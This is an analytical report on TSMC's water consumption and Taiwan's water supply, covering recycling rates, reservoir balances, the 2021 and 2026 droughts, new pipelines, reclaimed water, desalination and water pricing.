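TSMC had aimed to cut water use per layer by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2030. In 2025, water use per layer was 8.8 per cent above the 2010 level, and the company now gives priority to a different measure, its "water positive" rate. This compares the water TSMC takes in with the amount it replaces or returns, counting reclaimed water, desalinated seawater and projects such as refilling groundwater in Japan. The rate was 21 per cent in 2025, and the goal for 2030 is more than 65 per cent. It is a reasonable measure of the company's effect on water supplies, but it can improve even while the fabs use water less efficiently.

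### What a higher recycling rate can do

The recycling rate is the share of a fab's water use that it meets by treating and reusing its own water. In the simplest case:

**intake = process need × (1 − recycling rate)**

Suppose a fab's processes need 100,000 tonnes of water a day. The fab takes in 15,000 tonnes if it recycles 85 per cent of its water, and 10,000 tonnes, a third less, if it recycles 90 per cent. TSMC's recycling rate fell from 90.3 per cent in 2023 to 86.2 per cent in 2025, which would raise intake by 42 per cent for the same process need.

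Raising the recycling rate from 90 to 95 per cent would save another 5,000 tonnes a day and halve the fab's remaining intake, but it would be much harder. Fabs recycle their cleanest wastewater first, so the rest is the dirtiest and costs the most to treat. Reverse osmosis also always leaves brine. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the packaging company ASE has a recycling plant in Kaohsiung that can treat 30,000 tonnes a day and recovers about 75 per cent. At full capacity, that leaves about 7,500 tonnes a day to treat further or discharge. Evaporating the brine would recover more water, but it takes energy and adds to the heat that the site must remove.

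Contaminants that treatment misses also build up. If each use adds the same amount and only discharged water removes them, their concentration levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − recycling rate) times what a single use adds. That is 6.7 times at 85 per cent recycling, 10 times at 90 per cent and 20 times at 95 per cent. Some of these contaminants can damage chips at levels that instruments can barely detect, so the first sign of too much recycling may be a rise in chip failures.

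The formula leaves out a lot of the water TSMC uses. The company recycled 319 million tonnes in 2025. Even if all of that was process water, a recycling rate of 86.2 per cent would mean that its processes needed 370 million tonnes and that it took in only 51 million. It actually took in 151 million. The formula ignores evaporation from cooling towers, water used in scrubbers, brine from purification and the water that employees use. It also assumes that recycled water goes back into the process, but much of it goes to cooling and scrubbing. Recycling supplied about 68 per cent of all the water TSMC used.

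United Microelectronics recycles 84.3 per cent of its process water, close to TSMC's figure, but recycling rates are a poor guide to how much water a company takes in for each wafer.

### TSMC's share of Taiwan's water

An average fab uses about 20,000 tonnes of water a day, according to an estimate by the non-profit China Water Risk reported in Fortune (2021). SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, says in *Ripple Effects* (2025) that a single fab can use up to 10 million US gallons (about 38,000 tonnes) a day. These tonnages are more helpful than the sources' comparisons to cities, which assume very different water use per person. Fortune compares its figure to the use of a city of 58,000 people, while SEMI compares its own to that of a city of 300,000.

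TSMC uses a small share of Taiwan's water. Taiwan uses about 17 billion tonnes a year, of which farms take roughly 70 per cent, households 20 per cent and industry 10 per cent, though the split varies between wet and dry years. TSMC's 132 million tonnes equal about 0.8 per cent of the total, 8 per cent of industrial use, 4 per cent of household use and 1 per cent of farm use.

Among the electronics manufacturers covered by *From Silicon Shield to Carbon Lock-in*, TSMC accounted for all of the increase in water use between 2015 and 2020. The memory maker Winbond cut its use by 48 per cent over the same period and the display maker Innolux by 16 per cent, but these savings hardly affected the total.

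National shares can also be misleading, because water is expensive to move and a surplus in one region may do little to help another. The sustainability report compares TSMC's water use with the public supply around each of its main science parks.

| Science park | Public supply (tonnes a day) | TSMC's use (tonnes a day) | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 660,000 | 98,000 | 14.8% |
| Central Taiwan (Taichung) | 1,600,000 | 62,000 | 3.9% |
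| Southern Taiwan (Tainan) | 970,000 | 120,000 | 12.4% |
| Southern Taiwan (Nanzih, Kaohsiung) | 1,680,000 | 19,000 | 1.1% |

The table's figures for TSMC in the four parks add up to 299,000 tonnes a day, which matches the company's tap water use for all of Taiwan. The table therefore seems to leave out reclaimed water. Most of that goes to Tainan, so TSMC's share of all the water used there would be higher. Its share in Kaohsiung will probably rise, since the fab there only began volume production in late 2025. Households and other companies depend on the same supplies. TSMC's demand hardly falls even when it makes fewer wafers, so its share rises whenever a district's supply runs low.

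## Why southern Taiwan runs short of water

Southern Taiwan gets more rain than most of Europe, but nearly all of it falls between May and October, and its reservoirs are too small to store much of it for the dry half of the year. After a very dry winter, the south can go from flood to shortage in less than a year, as it did between the summer of 2025 and June 2026. Wei made his joke about water trucks just as that dry spell was ending.

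### How a rainy island runs dry

Taiwan averages about 2,500 mm of rain a year, roughly four times as much as London. The south gets most of its rain from May to early autumn. A front that stalls near the island brings the "plum rains" in May and June, and typhoons and moist southwesterly winds bring more rain in summer and early autumn. In winter, northeasterly winds drop their rain on the north and east, while mountains almost 4,000 metres high shelter the southwest.

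Taiwan's rivers are short and steep, so storm water reaches the sea quickly unless a reservoir catches it. The water also arrives in bursts. In 2024, Typhoon Gaemi added about 974 million tonnes to the island's reservoirs in two days, according to Yeh's *Reservoirs get a massive boost from Gaemi*.

Taiwan's largest reservoir, Zengwen, on the border of Chiayi and Tainan, can't store all the water that storms bring. Taiwan News reported that it took in 1.17 billion tonnes over 39 days of storms, apparently in the summer of 2025, and that its operators released 1.16 billion. The released water was more than twice the reservoir's capacity and would cover Tainan's public supply for about three years.

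Silt makes the storage problem worse. Taiwan's mountains are steep and their rock crumbles easily, so every big storm washes mud into the reservoirs. Typhoon Morakot left about 90 million cubic metres of silt in Zengwen in 2009. Zengwen's usable capacity was about 492 million tonnes, judging by Water Resources Agency figures for February 1, 2026, but only about 450 million judging by the August figures in 吳 (2026), *豪雨猛灌曾文水庫！蓄水率升至86.2% 今有望叩關9成*. Silt from the 2025 storms could explain the difference, but so could a change in the water level that engineers count as full. Dredgers removed 3.9 million cubic metres from Zengwen between December and early June, about twice the usual amount but less than a tenth of the apparent loss.

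### A simple reservoir balance

The water in a reservoir follows a simple sum:

**storage at the end = storage at the start + inflow − use**

"Use" here means everything that leaves, including irrigation, evaporation and water released downstream.

Tainan relies mainly on the Zengwen reservoir, the smaller Wushantou reservoir that it feeds, and the Nanhua reservoir. The three held about 397 million tonnes of water on February 1, 2026. By June 3 they held 72 million, according to washinmura.jp's *Rainfall in Catchment Areas Less Than 50% of Historical Average* (2026), a machine-made English version of a news agency report. Use therefore exceeded inflow by 325 million tonnes in 122 days, or about 2.7 million tonnes a day.

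Most of that water probably went to farms. The public supply around TSMC's Tainan fabs is about 970,000 tonnes a day, or 118 million tonnes over the period. Even if all of it came from the reservoirs, it would account for only a little over a third of the fall. Irrigation for the spring rice crop is the obvious explanation for most of the rest. Some water also evaporated or went to neighbouring districts, and the lower capacity figure for Zengwen may account for up to 40 million tonnes. At their 2025 rate of 120,000 tonnes of tap water a day, the fabs would have used about 15 million tonnes, or less than 5 per cent of the fall.

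With no rain and no irrigation, 72 million tonnes of water would have met a demand of 970,000 tonnes a day for 74 days. Operators can't drain a reservoir completely, which would have shortened that time, but water from other sources would have extended it.

### The dry spell of 2026

Western Taiwan had 24.3 mm of rain between December and late February, 17 per cent of the seasonal average and the least since records began in 1951 (Chang and Lee, 2026, *Western Taiwan sees driest winter on record*). The weather agency warned that spring rain was unlikely to end the drought.

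At that point the north looked worse than the south. Hsinchu's Baoshan reservoir was about 32 per cent full, the lowest level in Taiwan, according to Taiwan News. A deputy economic affairs minister told the public not to worry, saying the government would issue orange or red alerts only if the shortage affected households. Taiwan's water alerts run from blue (normal) through green, yellow and orange to red, when the authorities shut off water district by district. On March 24, the agency moved Taichung to green, which is little more than a request to save water. TVBS News reported the change in *Taiwan is running out of water and chips may be next* (2026), whose title is much more alarming than the alert.

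By late March the agency was lowering the pressure in household mains from 10 pm to 5 am, and companies were voluntarily using up to 7 per cent less water. The agency thought they couldn't save more without harming production, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The newspaper called these measures rationing, but Premier Cho Jung-tai was still trying to avoid the kind in which homes take turns going without water.

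Taiwan News reported that rainfall in the catchments of Tainan's reservoirs had been between 34 and 58 per cent of average since November. *台南人免排隊提水、洗澡水壓仍強 全靠水利署2大隱藏版神操作* (廖, 2026) reports that the city's water alert nevertheless stayed at "normal", and credits a new pipeline between reservoirs and more than 100,000 tonnes of water a day sent north from Kaohsiung. That is close to the amount of tap water TSMC's Tainan fabs use each day.

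In late April, Irrigation Agency head Tsai Sheng-fu said the drought was over in Kaohsiung and that the Zengwen and Wushantou reservoirs held at least a third more water than in the droughts of 2021 and 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2026). He added that Tainan still needed watching. Little rain fell in Tainan in the following weeks, and on June 3 Zengwen was below 10 per cent of capacity.

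By June 6, after rain had arrived, the three Tainan reservoirs held about 83 million tonnes, and the economic affairs ministry said public supplies were safe to the end of June with about a month's reserve, 謝 reported. The storms of June 4 to 12 brought about 450 million tonnes of water to Taiwan's main reservoirs, according to CNA's *曾文水庫蓄水率升破2成 網友用AI製圖秒懂水庫有效庫容量* (2026). Zengwen passed 20 per cent of capacity on the night of June 11. That day, the Water Resources Agency extended its assurance to the end of September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026). The economic affairs minister repeated the assurance on June 12 but said he would keep watching the water needed for irrigation, according to CNA's *曾文水庫蓄水率升破2成、烏山頭4成 經部：9月底前供應無虞* (2026).

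More plum rain and Typhoon Bavi had filled the main reservoirs to about 80 per cent or more by July 20 (CNA, *曾文蓄水率逾8成 水利署：確保2期稻作穩定供灌*, 2026). Zengwen Reservoir alone had gained 340 million tonnes of water in 47 days (林, *47天激增一座「翡翠水庫」水量！曾文水庫重啟發電、二期農灌*, 2026). By August 24, seven reservoirs were full (SETN, *大雨狂倒水庫大進補！全台7水庫「蓄水率達100%」 曾文水庫逾97%驚人*).

| Date in 2026 | Zengwen reservoir | Source |
|---|---|---|
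| February 1 | 59% | Water Resources Agency |
| June 3 | 9.5% | washinmura.jp |
| June 12 | 21.7% | CNA |
| July 21 | Over 86% | 林 |
| August 24 | 97% | SETN |

Wei's worry in May about trucks was sensible, because Tainan's reservoirs were still falling and nobody knew when the heavy plum rains would arrive. But the fabs weren't about to run out of water. Even at their lowest, in early June, the reservoirs held about two months of public supply. If the rain had come in August instead of June, the government would probably have had to impose real cuts.

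After Typhoon Champi, the main reservoirs were 84 to 100 per cent full by late October 2026 (林, 2026, *迎接枯水期不慌！薔琵颱風挹注2.76億噸水量 曾文水庫恢復發電放水*). The Water Resources Agency expected no trouble before the end of the year. This is a good start to the dry season, but it doesn't guarantee enough water in the spring of 2027. The Zengwen reservoir seems to have been overflowing in the summer of 2025, and it was nearly empty less than a year later. Tsai said in April that forecasters expected El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to develop in the second half of 2026. El Niño often brings Taiwan a wetter winter and spring, though not reliably.

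### The drought of 2021

The 2021 drought was Taiwan's worst in more than half a century. No typhoon made landfall in 2020, for the first time since 1964, so the reservoirs did not refill before the dry season. A dry winter followed, and the plum rains came late. Zengwen Reservoir was nearly empty (Taipei Times, 2023).

The tightest restrictions were in central Taiwan. From April 6, 2021, homes and businesses in Taichung, Miaoli and northern Changhua had no running water two days a week, and large industrial users in Taichung had to cut their use by 15 per cent. Limits were milder in Hsinchu and Tainan, where large users had to cut back but homes had no regular shut-offs. Tainan's public supply averaged 914,000 tonnes a day that April, about 6 per cent less than the 969,000 tonnes a year earlier, according to the South Water Resources Bureau.

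The government had already stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, around a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated farmland, and paid the affected farmers by the hectare. It also tried cloud seeding at Zengwen on April 18, apparently in 2021, but only 4.8 mm of rain fell, according to PTS's *Cloud-seeding at Zengwen Has Brought Only 4.8mm Rain*. In October 2026, 73 mm of rain brought Zengwen about 9 million tonnes of water. At the same rate, 4.8 mm would bring about 600,000 tonnes, less than a day's supply for Tainan, and dry ground would soak up some of that.

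TSMC began ordering small amounts of water by truck in February 2021, partly to rehearse for a worse shortage. It also saved and recycled more water in its fabs. The drought eased in early June, when plum rains and Tropical Storm Choi-wan brought about 170 million tonnes of water to the reservoirs' catchments within days. Chen reported in *MOEA to end some water restrictions* that the government then suspended rationing in the three central districts.

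TSMC said the drought did not affect production, and its sales and shipments show no sign of a disruption. The company shipped the equivalent of 14.2 million 12-inch wafers in 2021, up from 12.4 million in 2020, and its revenue rose slightly between the first and second quarters. Wafers started in April or May might not have shipped until the third quarter, but shipments rose then too. These totals could still hide a small loss, since chips were scarce worldwide and TSMC could have sold more than it made. Its fabs in Taiwan took in 43 per cent more tap water in 2025 than in 2021, so an equally severe drought would now be harder to get through unless the extra water supplies built since then make up the difference.

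### What water trucks can do

A large water tanker carries about 20 tonnes, so delivering 10,000 tonnes a day takes 500 trips, or one arrival about every three minutes, day and night. If a round trip takes four hours, including filling and unloading, each tanker can make six trips a day, and the deliveries require about 84 tankers.

| Purpose | Tonnes a day | Trips a day | Tankers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
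| Making up for a 7% cut at TSMC's Tainan fabs | 8,400 | 420 | 70 |
| Supplying 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 | 500 | 84 |
| Replacing all tap water at those fabs | 120,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Trucks could make up for a modest cut in the fabs' water supply for a while, at considerable expense, but they could not replace the mains because a tanker would have to arrive every 14 seconds.

The tankers also need a source of water. In the spring of 2026, Tainan had 19 emergency wells ready that could supply industry with up to 30,000 tonnes a day, and seven mobile purification units that could produce 2,800 tonnes, according to Taiwan News. The wells alone could fill 1,500 tankers a day, so finding enough vehicles and drivers might be harder than finding water, at least in a drought like that one.

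In March 2026, the authorities sent water tankers to rice farmers in Hsinchu and Miaoli, mainly those at the far ends of the irrigation canals, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

### Who loses water first

Taiwan's Water Act puts household and public supply first and farming second, with industry further down. In practice, farms usually lose water before fabs do, because fabs share the public network with households. The law lets the government restrict other users to protect that network if it compensates them for serious losses. Officials usually start by reducing irrigation. If that is not enough, they lower the pressure at night and then order large users to cut back. They shut off water to whole districts only as a last resort.

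Farms are the obvious place to save water because they use so much of it. If irrigation takes a million tonnes a day, a 30 per cent saving frees 300,000 tonnes, compared with 8,400 tonnes from a 7 per cent saving at TSMC's Tainan fabs. Officials have to decide early whether to stop irrigation, because a farmer loses the season if it stops before planting, and also loses the seedlings, fertiliser and work if it stops later.

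Many farmers see this as sacrificing rice for chips. In 2021 they complained that the payments did not make up for customers who went elsewhere, or for the income lost by people who plough and harvest other farmers' fields. They also had less say than the chipmakers over where new demand for water would arise. The government answered that households needed the water too, that it was paying compensation and that industry was also saving water. All of that was true, but the burden was very uneven, because farmers without irrigation lost a whole crop while TSMC had a record year.

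Water ran short again in 2023. Southern Taiwan had received only 1,299 mm of rain in 2022, its lowest total since 1992, and the government suspended irrigation for the first rice crop in Tainan and Chiayi, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

In 2026 the government avoided this in the south, where farmers irrigated their first crop until it finished on May 31. Farmers in Hsinchu and Miaoli had water for three days and then none for three days, which the agriculture ministry expected to save up to 30 per cent of the water. The ministry also gave farmers more time to apply to switch from rice to other grains. Asked whether it would tell farmers to leave fields fallow, the minister, Chen Junne-jih, said only that he would rely on a range of measures.

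The irrigation that saved the crop probably did more than anything else to empty Tainan's reservoirs that spring, so the government was relying on the plum rains to come in time. They did, but if they had failed, households and fabs would have entered the summer with less water than if officials had stopped irrigation in January.

### What climate studies project for drought

Taiwan's official 2021 climate assessment projects more rain overall but also longer dry spells. If greenhouse gas emissions are very high, it projects that annual rainfall will rise by about 15 per cent by mid-century and 31 per cent by the end of the century. The longest run of days without rain each year would grow by about 5 per cent and 12 per cent by the same dates. With low emissions, dry spells would hardly change.

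The researchers used past observations to adjust the results of dozens of global climate models to Taiwan's terrain, because global models are too coarse to represent the island's mountains properly. They studied typhoons separately with a more detailed atmospheric model. It projected about 15 per cent fewer typhoons affecting Taiwan by mid-century and 55 per cent fewer by the end of the century in the high-emissions scenario, though a larger share would be strong.

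The typhoon projection matters most for the south's reservoirs, since the 2021 drought began with a year in which no typhoon made landfall. It is also one of the least certain projections, because Taiwan is small enough that a slight shift in typical storm tracks can change the result a lot, and few models simulate typhoons well. Many researchers also now consider the high-emissions scenario unlikely.

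For the next couple of decades, ordinary variation will probably matter more than the trend. A 5 per cent increase would make a 60-day dry spell three days longer, whereas western Taiwan got 83 per cent less rain than average in the winter of 2026. Heavier rain won't help much in the dry season if the reservoirs are already full when it falls, and it will wash more silt into them. Tsai said in April that droughts and floods had become routine and that officials often had to deal with both in the same year.

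## How Taiwan is securing more water

Taiwan is laying pipelines between its reservoirs, drawing water from beneath its riverbeds and building plants to purify wastewater and seawater. The Water Resources Agency says it has added 2.63 million tonnes a day of supply since 2017 and expects to add about 1.2 million more by 2031 (許, 2026, *全台水庫蓄水率逾8成！水利署提前部署枯水期 跨區調度、節水備援穩供水*). The supply added since 2017 equals more than a quarter of household use. These figures are capacities, some of which can go unused when a river is dry or a reservoir is empty.

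| Project | Tonnes a day | Status | Does it add water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da'an–Dajia pipeline, central Taiwan | 255,000 | Opened July 2026 | Mostly moves it |
| Shimen–Hsinchu pipeline | 300,000 | Due June 2028 | Mostly moves it |
| Laonong River works, Pingtung | 100,000 | Finished October 2026 | Yes, when the river has enough |
| Qiaotou reclaimed water for TSMC's Kaohsiung fab | 25,500 | Due to start in 2026 | Yes |
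| Hsinchu desalination plant | 100,000 | Trial run in 2027 | Yes |

### Is the Pearl Chain plan "almost complete"?

In 2023, after the 2021 drought, the agency proposed the Pearl Chain plan to connect the reservoirs and weirs of western Taiwan. Eleven of its 16 trunk pipelines were ready by late July 2026, according to *打通「珍珠串」關鍵！大安大甲溪聯通管正式啟用 中部每日新增25.5萬噸供水* (張, 2026). The latest opened on July 25, so probably only ten were ready when President Lai called the plan almost complete on June 12.

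Other officials were more careful. CNA reported that on the day of Lai's speech, Premier Cho Jung-tai said the government would complete the plan step by step. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan aims to finish water pipeline network in 2-3 years* (2026) reported that in October a senior agency official hoped to finish the network within two to three years. That would put completion in late 2028 at the earliest, so "well advanced" would have been a fairer description.

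Lai's phrase describes Tainan better than Hsinchu. The pipeline between the Zengwen and Nanhua reservoirs is finished, and another connects Nanhua to the Gaoping River system in Kaohsiung and Pingtung. Hsinchu can get water from Taoyuan, its northern neighbour, but its larger link to the Shimen reservoir is still under construction.

That link will carry untreated water from Shimen to Hsinchu's Second Baoshan reservoir. It costs NT$10.3 billion (about US$325 million) and was 61.6 per cent built at the end of July, slightly ahead of schedule, according to *石門新竹聯通管貫通提前1個月完工 陳金德：強化桃竹苗供水穩定* (謝, 2026). Workers broke through the main tunnel in May, a month early, despite flooding and collapses where it crosses a geological fault. They still have to bury pipes under two roads.

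The new line in central Taiwan runs 16 km from the Shigang weir in Taichung to the Liyutan reservoir in Miaoli. It lets one source supply water when the other can't, for example when a storm makes the river too muddy to treat.

The plan's benefit so far is unclear. In June, Cho put the benefit of transfers and water saving at about 1.1 billion tonnes, according to CNA's *水利署：全台供水穩定至9月底* (2026). Four days later, SETN reported 520 million tonnes. Neither report gives the period its figure covers, and both figures combine transferred water with saved water.

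The agency reports that it moved 330 million tonnes of water between regions from June to October 2026, or about 2.2 million tonnes a day. That is more than eight times the capacity of the new Taichung line, so the total probably includes a lot of water that older pipelines would have carried anyway.

Lo Wei-cheng, a professor of water engineering at National Cheng Kung University, told SETN that connecting the water sources had helped a lot and that water alerts had stayed well under control in early 2026. SETN itself argued that the winter was drier than that of 2021 and that the pipelines had kept the water running. The water sent from Kaohsiung to Tainan helped, but the summer before had also been much wetter in the south than the one before the 2021 drought.

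### What a pipeline can do

Suppose region A has 90 million tonnes in its reservoir and region B has 30 million. Each region uses a million tonnes a day, and no rain falls. The table shows how long each reservoir lasts with no pipeline, a pipeline that carries 300,000 tonnes a day from A to B, and a pipeline large enough to share all the water equally.

| | No pipeline | 300,000 tonnes a day | Equal sharing |
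|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 90 days | 69 days | 60 days |
| Region B | 30 days | 43 days | 60 days |

The pipeline moves water from A to B, so B's supply lasts longer and A's runs out sooner. The two regions still have 120 million tonnes in total. If each had started with 30 million tonnes, both would have run out after 30 days, however large the pipeline.

A pipeline increases the usable supply only when A's reservoir is full and spilling into the sea. A can then send the surplus to B, which saves its own water for later. Zengwen released more than a billion tonnes during the storms of 2025, so there is plenty of surplus. But a pipeline carrying 300,000 tonnes a day would move only about 12 million tonnes over a 39-day storm season, and B needs somewhere to store the water it saves.

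Linking regional water supplies helps most when one region is dry and its neighbour is not. This often happens in Taiwan because winter rain falls mainly in the north and east. When the whole west coast is in drought, as in early 2026, the regions have less water to share.

### Water from beneath riverbeds

After a typhoon, a river can carry so much mud that treatment plants can't use the water, even though there is more than enough of it. The sand and gravel under the riverbed filter out much of the mud. Engineers bury perforated pipes or sink collecting wells in this layer and pump out the filtered water, which is much easier to treat.

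The newest of these projects, on the Laonong River in Pingtung, opened on October 17, 2026. It cost NT$2.35 billion (about US$75 million) and can supply 100,000 tonnes a day. It brings the capacity of the riverbed works in the Gaoping system to 900,000 tonnes a day, 550,000 more than in 2017, according to *屏東荖濃溪伏流水工程竣工！高屏溪日供水增至90萬噸 有望穩定南部高科技用水* (林, 2026). If the river has enough water, those 900,000 tonnes are more than half of the public supply around TSMC's Kaohsiung fab.

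The works also feed the pipeline to Nanhua, so the water can help supply Tainan. Builders had to route that connection through a tangle of pipes under a highway, according to 報新聞's *荖濃溪伏流水工程竣工 經濟部：高屏溪水系日供水達90萬噸* (2026). High groundwater also forced the builders to do some of the work underwater.

The project cost about NT$24,000 per tonne of daily capacity, compared with NT$34,000 for the Shimen–Hsinchu pipeline, which also depends on water being available at its source.

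Fine sediment can clog the gravel and the intakes, so operators monitor how muddy the water is and limit how fast it enters. More seriously, the water still comes from the river. Riverbed gravel holds some water after the surface flow drops, but it needs rain to refill it. The economic affairs ministry says riverbed water and groundwater helped the south get through the 2023 drought without cutting off districts in turn. The method therefore works in a dry year, but it probably wouldn't deliver 900,000 tonnes every day.

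### Reclaimed water

A typical reclaimed water plant takes conventionally treated sewage, removes more of the organic matter with bacteria and membranes, and then removes salts by reverse osmosis. Households produce sewage even in dry years, so the supply is far steadier than a river's.

According to TSMC's 2024 annual report, three plants were supplying its Tainan fabs with more than 67,000 tonnes of reclaimed water a day by the end of that year. One is TSMC's own plant in the science park, which opened in 2022 and was Taiwan's first private reclaimed water plant. The other two, Yongkang and Anping, began supplying TSMC in 2022 and 2023 respectively. TSMC says reclaimed water cut its use of city water in Tainan by 31 per cent.

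The fabs purify this water again before using it on wafers. Urea, which is common in sewage, is especially hard to remove because its molecules are small and carry no charge. Many of them pass through reverse osmosis membranes, and ion-exchange resin does not remove them, so fabs need a separate step to break urea down.

Well-treated wastewater can be better than tap water. TSMC found that its reclaimed water contained much less organic carbon and fewer dissolved salts. It adjusted its ultrapure water system to suit, which cut its use of several treatment chemicals by more than 20 per cent and made its activated carbon last 30 per cent longer.

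Reclaimed water met 17 per cent of the water needs of TSMC's Taiwan fabs in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2025, when the target was 15 per cent. The volume rose from 12.6 million tonnes in 2023 to 19.7 million in 2024 and 23.5 million in 2025. It grew faster than the share because the fabs' total demand for water was also rising.

Almost all of the gain in 2025 came from a change in how TSMC counts reclaimed water. In September, it began an exchange with companies near the Rende plant in Tainan, which is too far from TSMC's fabs to supply them directly. Those companies use the plant's reclaimed water, and TSMC counts it towards its own total. The exchange accounted for 0.8 million tonnes. Without it, the share would have been about 17.3 per cent, compared with 17.2 per cent in 2024. The exchange saves tap water in Tainan and is cheaper than a long pipeline, but it would not keep a fab running if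 the mains failed.

The next large increase should come from Kaohsiung, where the Qiaotou plant is due to supply TSMC's 2 nm fab with 25,500 tonnes of reclaimed water a day from 2026. That is more than the tap water the fab used in 2025, although the fab has since expanded. A full year's supply would raise reclaimed water to about 25 per cent of TSMC's water use if demand stayed at the 2025 level, or about 21 per cent if demand grew by 15 per cent. TSMC has also signed agreements for a plant in Hsinchu.

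TSMC's *2025 Climate and Nature Report* lists no separate 2030 target for reclaimed water. The company now includes reclaimed water in its broader "water positive" measure, which it wants to raise to 100 per cent by 2040. That makes it harder to check how much of the fabs' own supply will not depend on rain.

Reclaimed water also has physical limits. A reclamation plant needs sewers to collect wastewater and a second set of pipes to deliver the treated water, and it has to dispose of brine. Water that a fab reuses no longer flows into the river, which matters if anyone downstream relied on it.

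### Desalination

Desalination is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on rain. It uses reverse osmosis, as fabs do, but at much higher pressure. The Hsinchu plant should begin its trial run in 2027. It would supply 100,000 tonnes a day, about half of what the Hsinchu Science Park needs and almost exactly what TSMC's fabs there take from the mains.

In 2025, TSMC signed contracts for an additional 136,000 tonnes of desalinated water a day, equivalent to 45 per cent of its tap water use in Taiwan that year. The Hsinchu plant cannot make that much, so some must come from elsewhere, presumably the plant that the government plans in Tainan. The water cannot protect the fabs from a drought until the plants open.

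The main drawback is cost. A modern plant uses roughly 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of water. At about NT$4 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs about NT$14 a tonne, more than the full price of tap water. Operators also have to keep the plant running, or at least maintain its membranes, in wet years when nobody needs the water.

TSMC can easily afford this. Even at an assumed NT$40 a tonne, 136,000 tonnes a day would cost about NT$2 billion a year, or roughly 0.05 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Producing that much would take about 174 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.6 per cent of the electricity the company already uses. The same price would be a serious burden for households or farmers.

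### Silt and leaks

Removing silt restores a reservoir's lost storage. Crews dig the silt out when the water is low, pump it from the bottom or let a strong flow flush it through the dam. The agency says it has removed about 230 million cubic metres, more than the usable capacity of the Shimen reservoir.

But storms keep bringing more silt. Typhoon Morakot left more than 20 times as much in Zengwen as dredgers removed in the latest dry season. Their work made room for about four days of Tainan's public water supply, and that space is useful every time the reservoir fills. Dredging is therefore still worthwhile, but at that rate it cannot keep up with a big typhoon.

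Fixing leaks is a more certain way to secure water. Taiwan Water Corporation, the state utility that serves Taiwan outside Taipei, was losing roughly 12 to 13 per cent of its water through leaks in the early 2020s and wants to reduce that to 10 per cent by 2031. In a district like Tainan, each percentage point cut from the leakage rate saves about 9,700 tonnes a day. But replacing old mains is slow because crews have to dig up busy streets.

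Lowering water pressure also reduces leaks and costs almost nothing. It had saved about 12 million tonnes by the end of October 2026. Tighter management of irrigation saved 220 million tonnes, so farms again provided most of the savings.

### What water costs a fab

Water is very cheap in Taiwan. The basic tariff has hardly changed since 1994, and large users pay about NT$12 (38 US cents) a tonne.

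Since 2023, large water users have paid a levy in the dry months, from November to April. The standard rate is NT$3 for each tonne above 9,000 a month, but companies that recycle enough water can pay NT$2 or NT$1. The government charged half for the first three years to give industry time to invest in saving water. In June 2026 it announced a return to the full rate, with bills to go out by July 31, according to TechNews' *耗水費減半措施退場，大用水戶恢復全額繳費* (2026).

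A fab that pays the standard rate and uses 20,000 tonnes of tap water a day would use about 3.6 million tonnes in the dry months, almost all of it above the threshold.

| Yearly cost (NT$ million) | Half-rate levy | Full levy |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Levy | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Total | 92.9 | 98.3 |

The fab's bill rises by less than 6 per cent, or about US$170,000 a year. A company that spends billions of dollars to build a fab will not change its plans over that, and it would pay even less if the fab had a high recycling rate.

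At the same prices, TSMC pays roughly NT$1.3 billion a year for tap water in Taiwan, plus at most about NT$160 million for the levy. Together they come to about 0.04 per cent of its revenue. In 2025 TSMC spent NT$14.25 billion, nearly ten times that combined amount, on installing and running equipment to save and reclaim water. Some of that equipment treats wastewater that the company would have to clean anyway, but TSMC is spending this much to secure a reliable supply and permission to expand, clearly not to reduce its water bill.

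The levy may matter more to companies with thin profit margins and old equipment. A much higher tariff would encourage everyone to save water, but households would pay it too, which helps explain why governments have not changed the tariff for three decades.

### Will there be enough?

許's report gives the agency's target of 1.2 million tonnes a day by 2031 but no forecast of demand. Water use at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan rose by almost 15 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. If that growth continued, the fabs would need about 300 million tonnes in 2031, or 460,000 tonnes a day more than in 2025.

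That is nearly two-fifths of the planned increase, which leaves a reasonable amount for other users. But the agency's target includes improvements to regional supply systems, some of which may only move existing water around. If half of the 1.2 million tonnes were transfers, the growth in TSMC's water use would take more than three-quarters of the rest. That growth may well slow as the company's new fabs approach full capacity and become more efficient, though it is building more of them.

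The balance between supply and demand in each region matters more than the national total. Hsinchu uses about 690,000 tonnes of water a day, and officials say the Shimen pipeline and the desalination plant will together add 400,000 tonnes of backup. Only the 100,000 tonnes from the desalination plant are new water. The other 300,000 depend on the Shimen reservoir having enough to spare, and it also supplies Taoyuan.

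TSMC also prepares for times when these measures are not enough. Each fab keeps two days' water in backup tanks, and trucks and other sources are on standby to provide up to 20 per cent of its supply during restrictions. In Tainan, that would be 24,000 tonnes a day, or 1,200 loads for a 20-tonne tanker if trucks carried it all. TSMC reports that it lost no days of production to climate disasters from 2021 to 2025, including during the droughts of 2021 and 2023.

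### Objections to the projects

Taiwan relies on this mixture of measures partly because new reservoirs are unpopular. Residents of Meinong, a farming district of Kaohsiung, campaigned through the 1990s against a dam that they said would endanger the people below it and destroy a valley known for its butterflies. The government shelved the project in 2000. Nothing else stores as much summer rain as a large reservoir, but good sites are scarce and silt would gradually fill a new reservoir too.

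Desalination plants return brine to the sea, which can harm fish and shellfish near the outlet. To make 100,000 tonnes of fresh water, a plant that converts 45 per cent of its seawater takes in about 220,000 tonnes and returns the other 120,000 at about 1.8 times the original salinity. Long outfalls with many small openings generally dilute the brine quickly in open water with strong currents, but less quickly in shallow, sheltered places.

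Decades of pumping groundwater, much of it for fish farms, have caused parts of Pingtung's coast to sink, which is a reason to be cautious about Lai's remark that the county has plenty of groundwater. Riverbed works are less risky because they draw water from shallow gravel that the river refills each summer, but they could still reduce the water reaching wells and farms downstream if operators pump hard in a dry spring.

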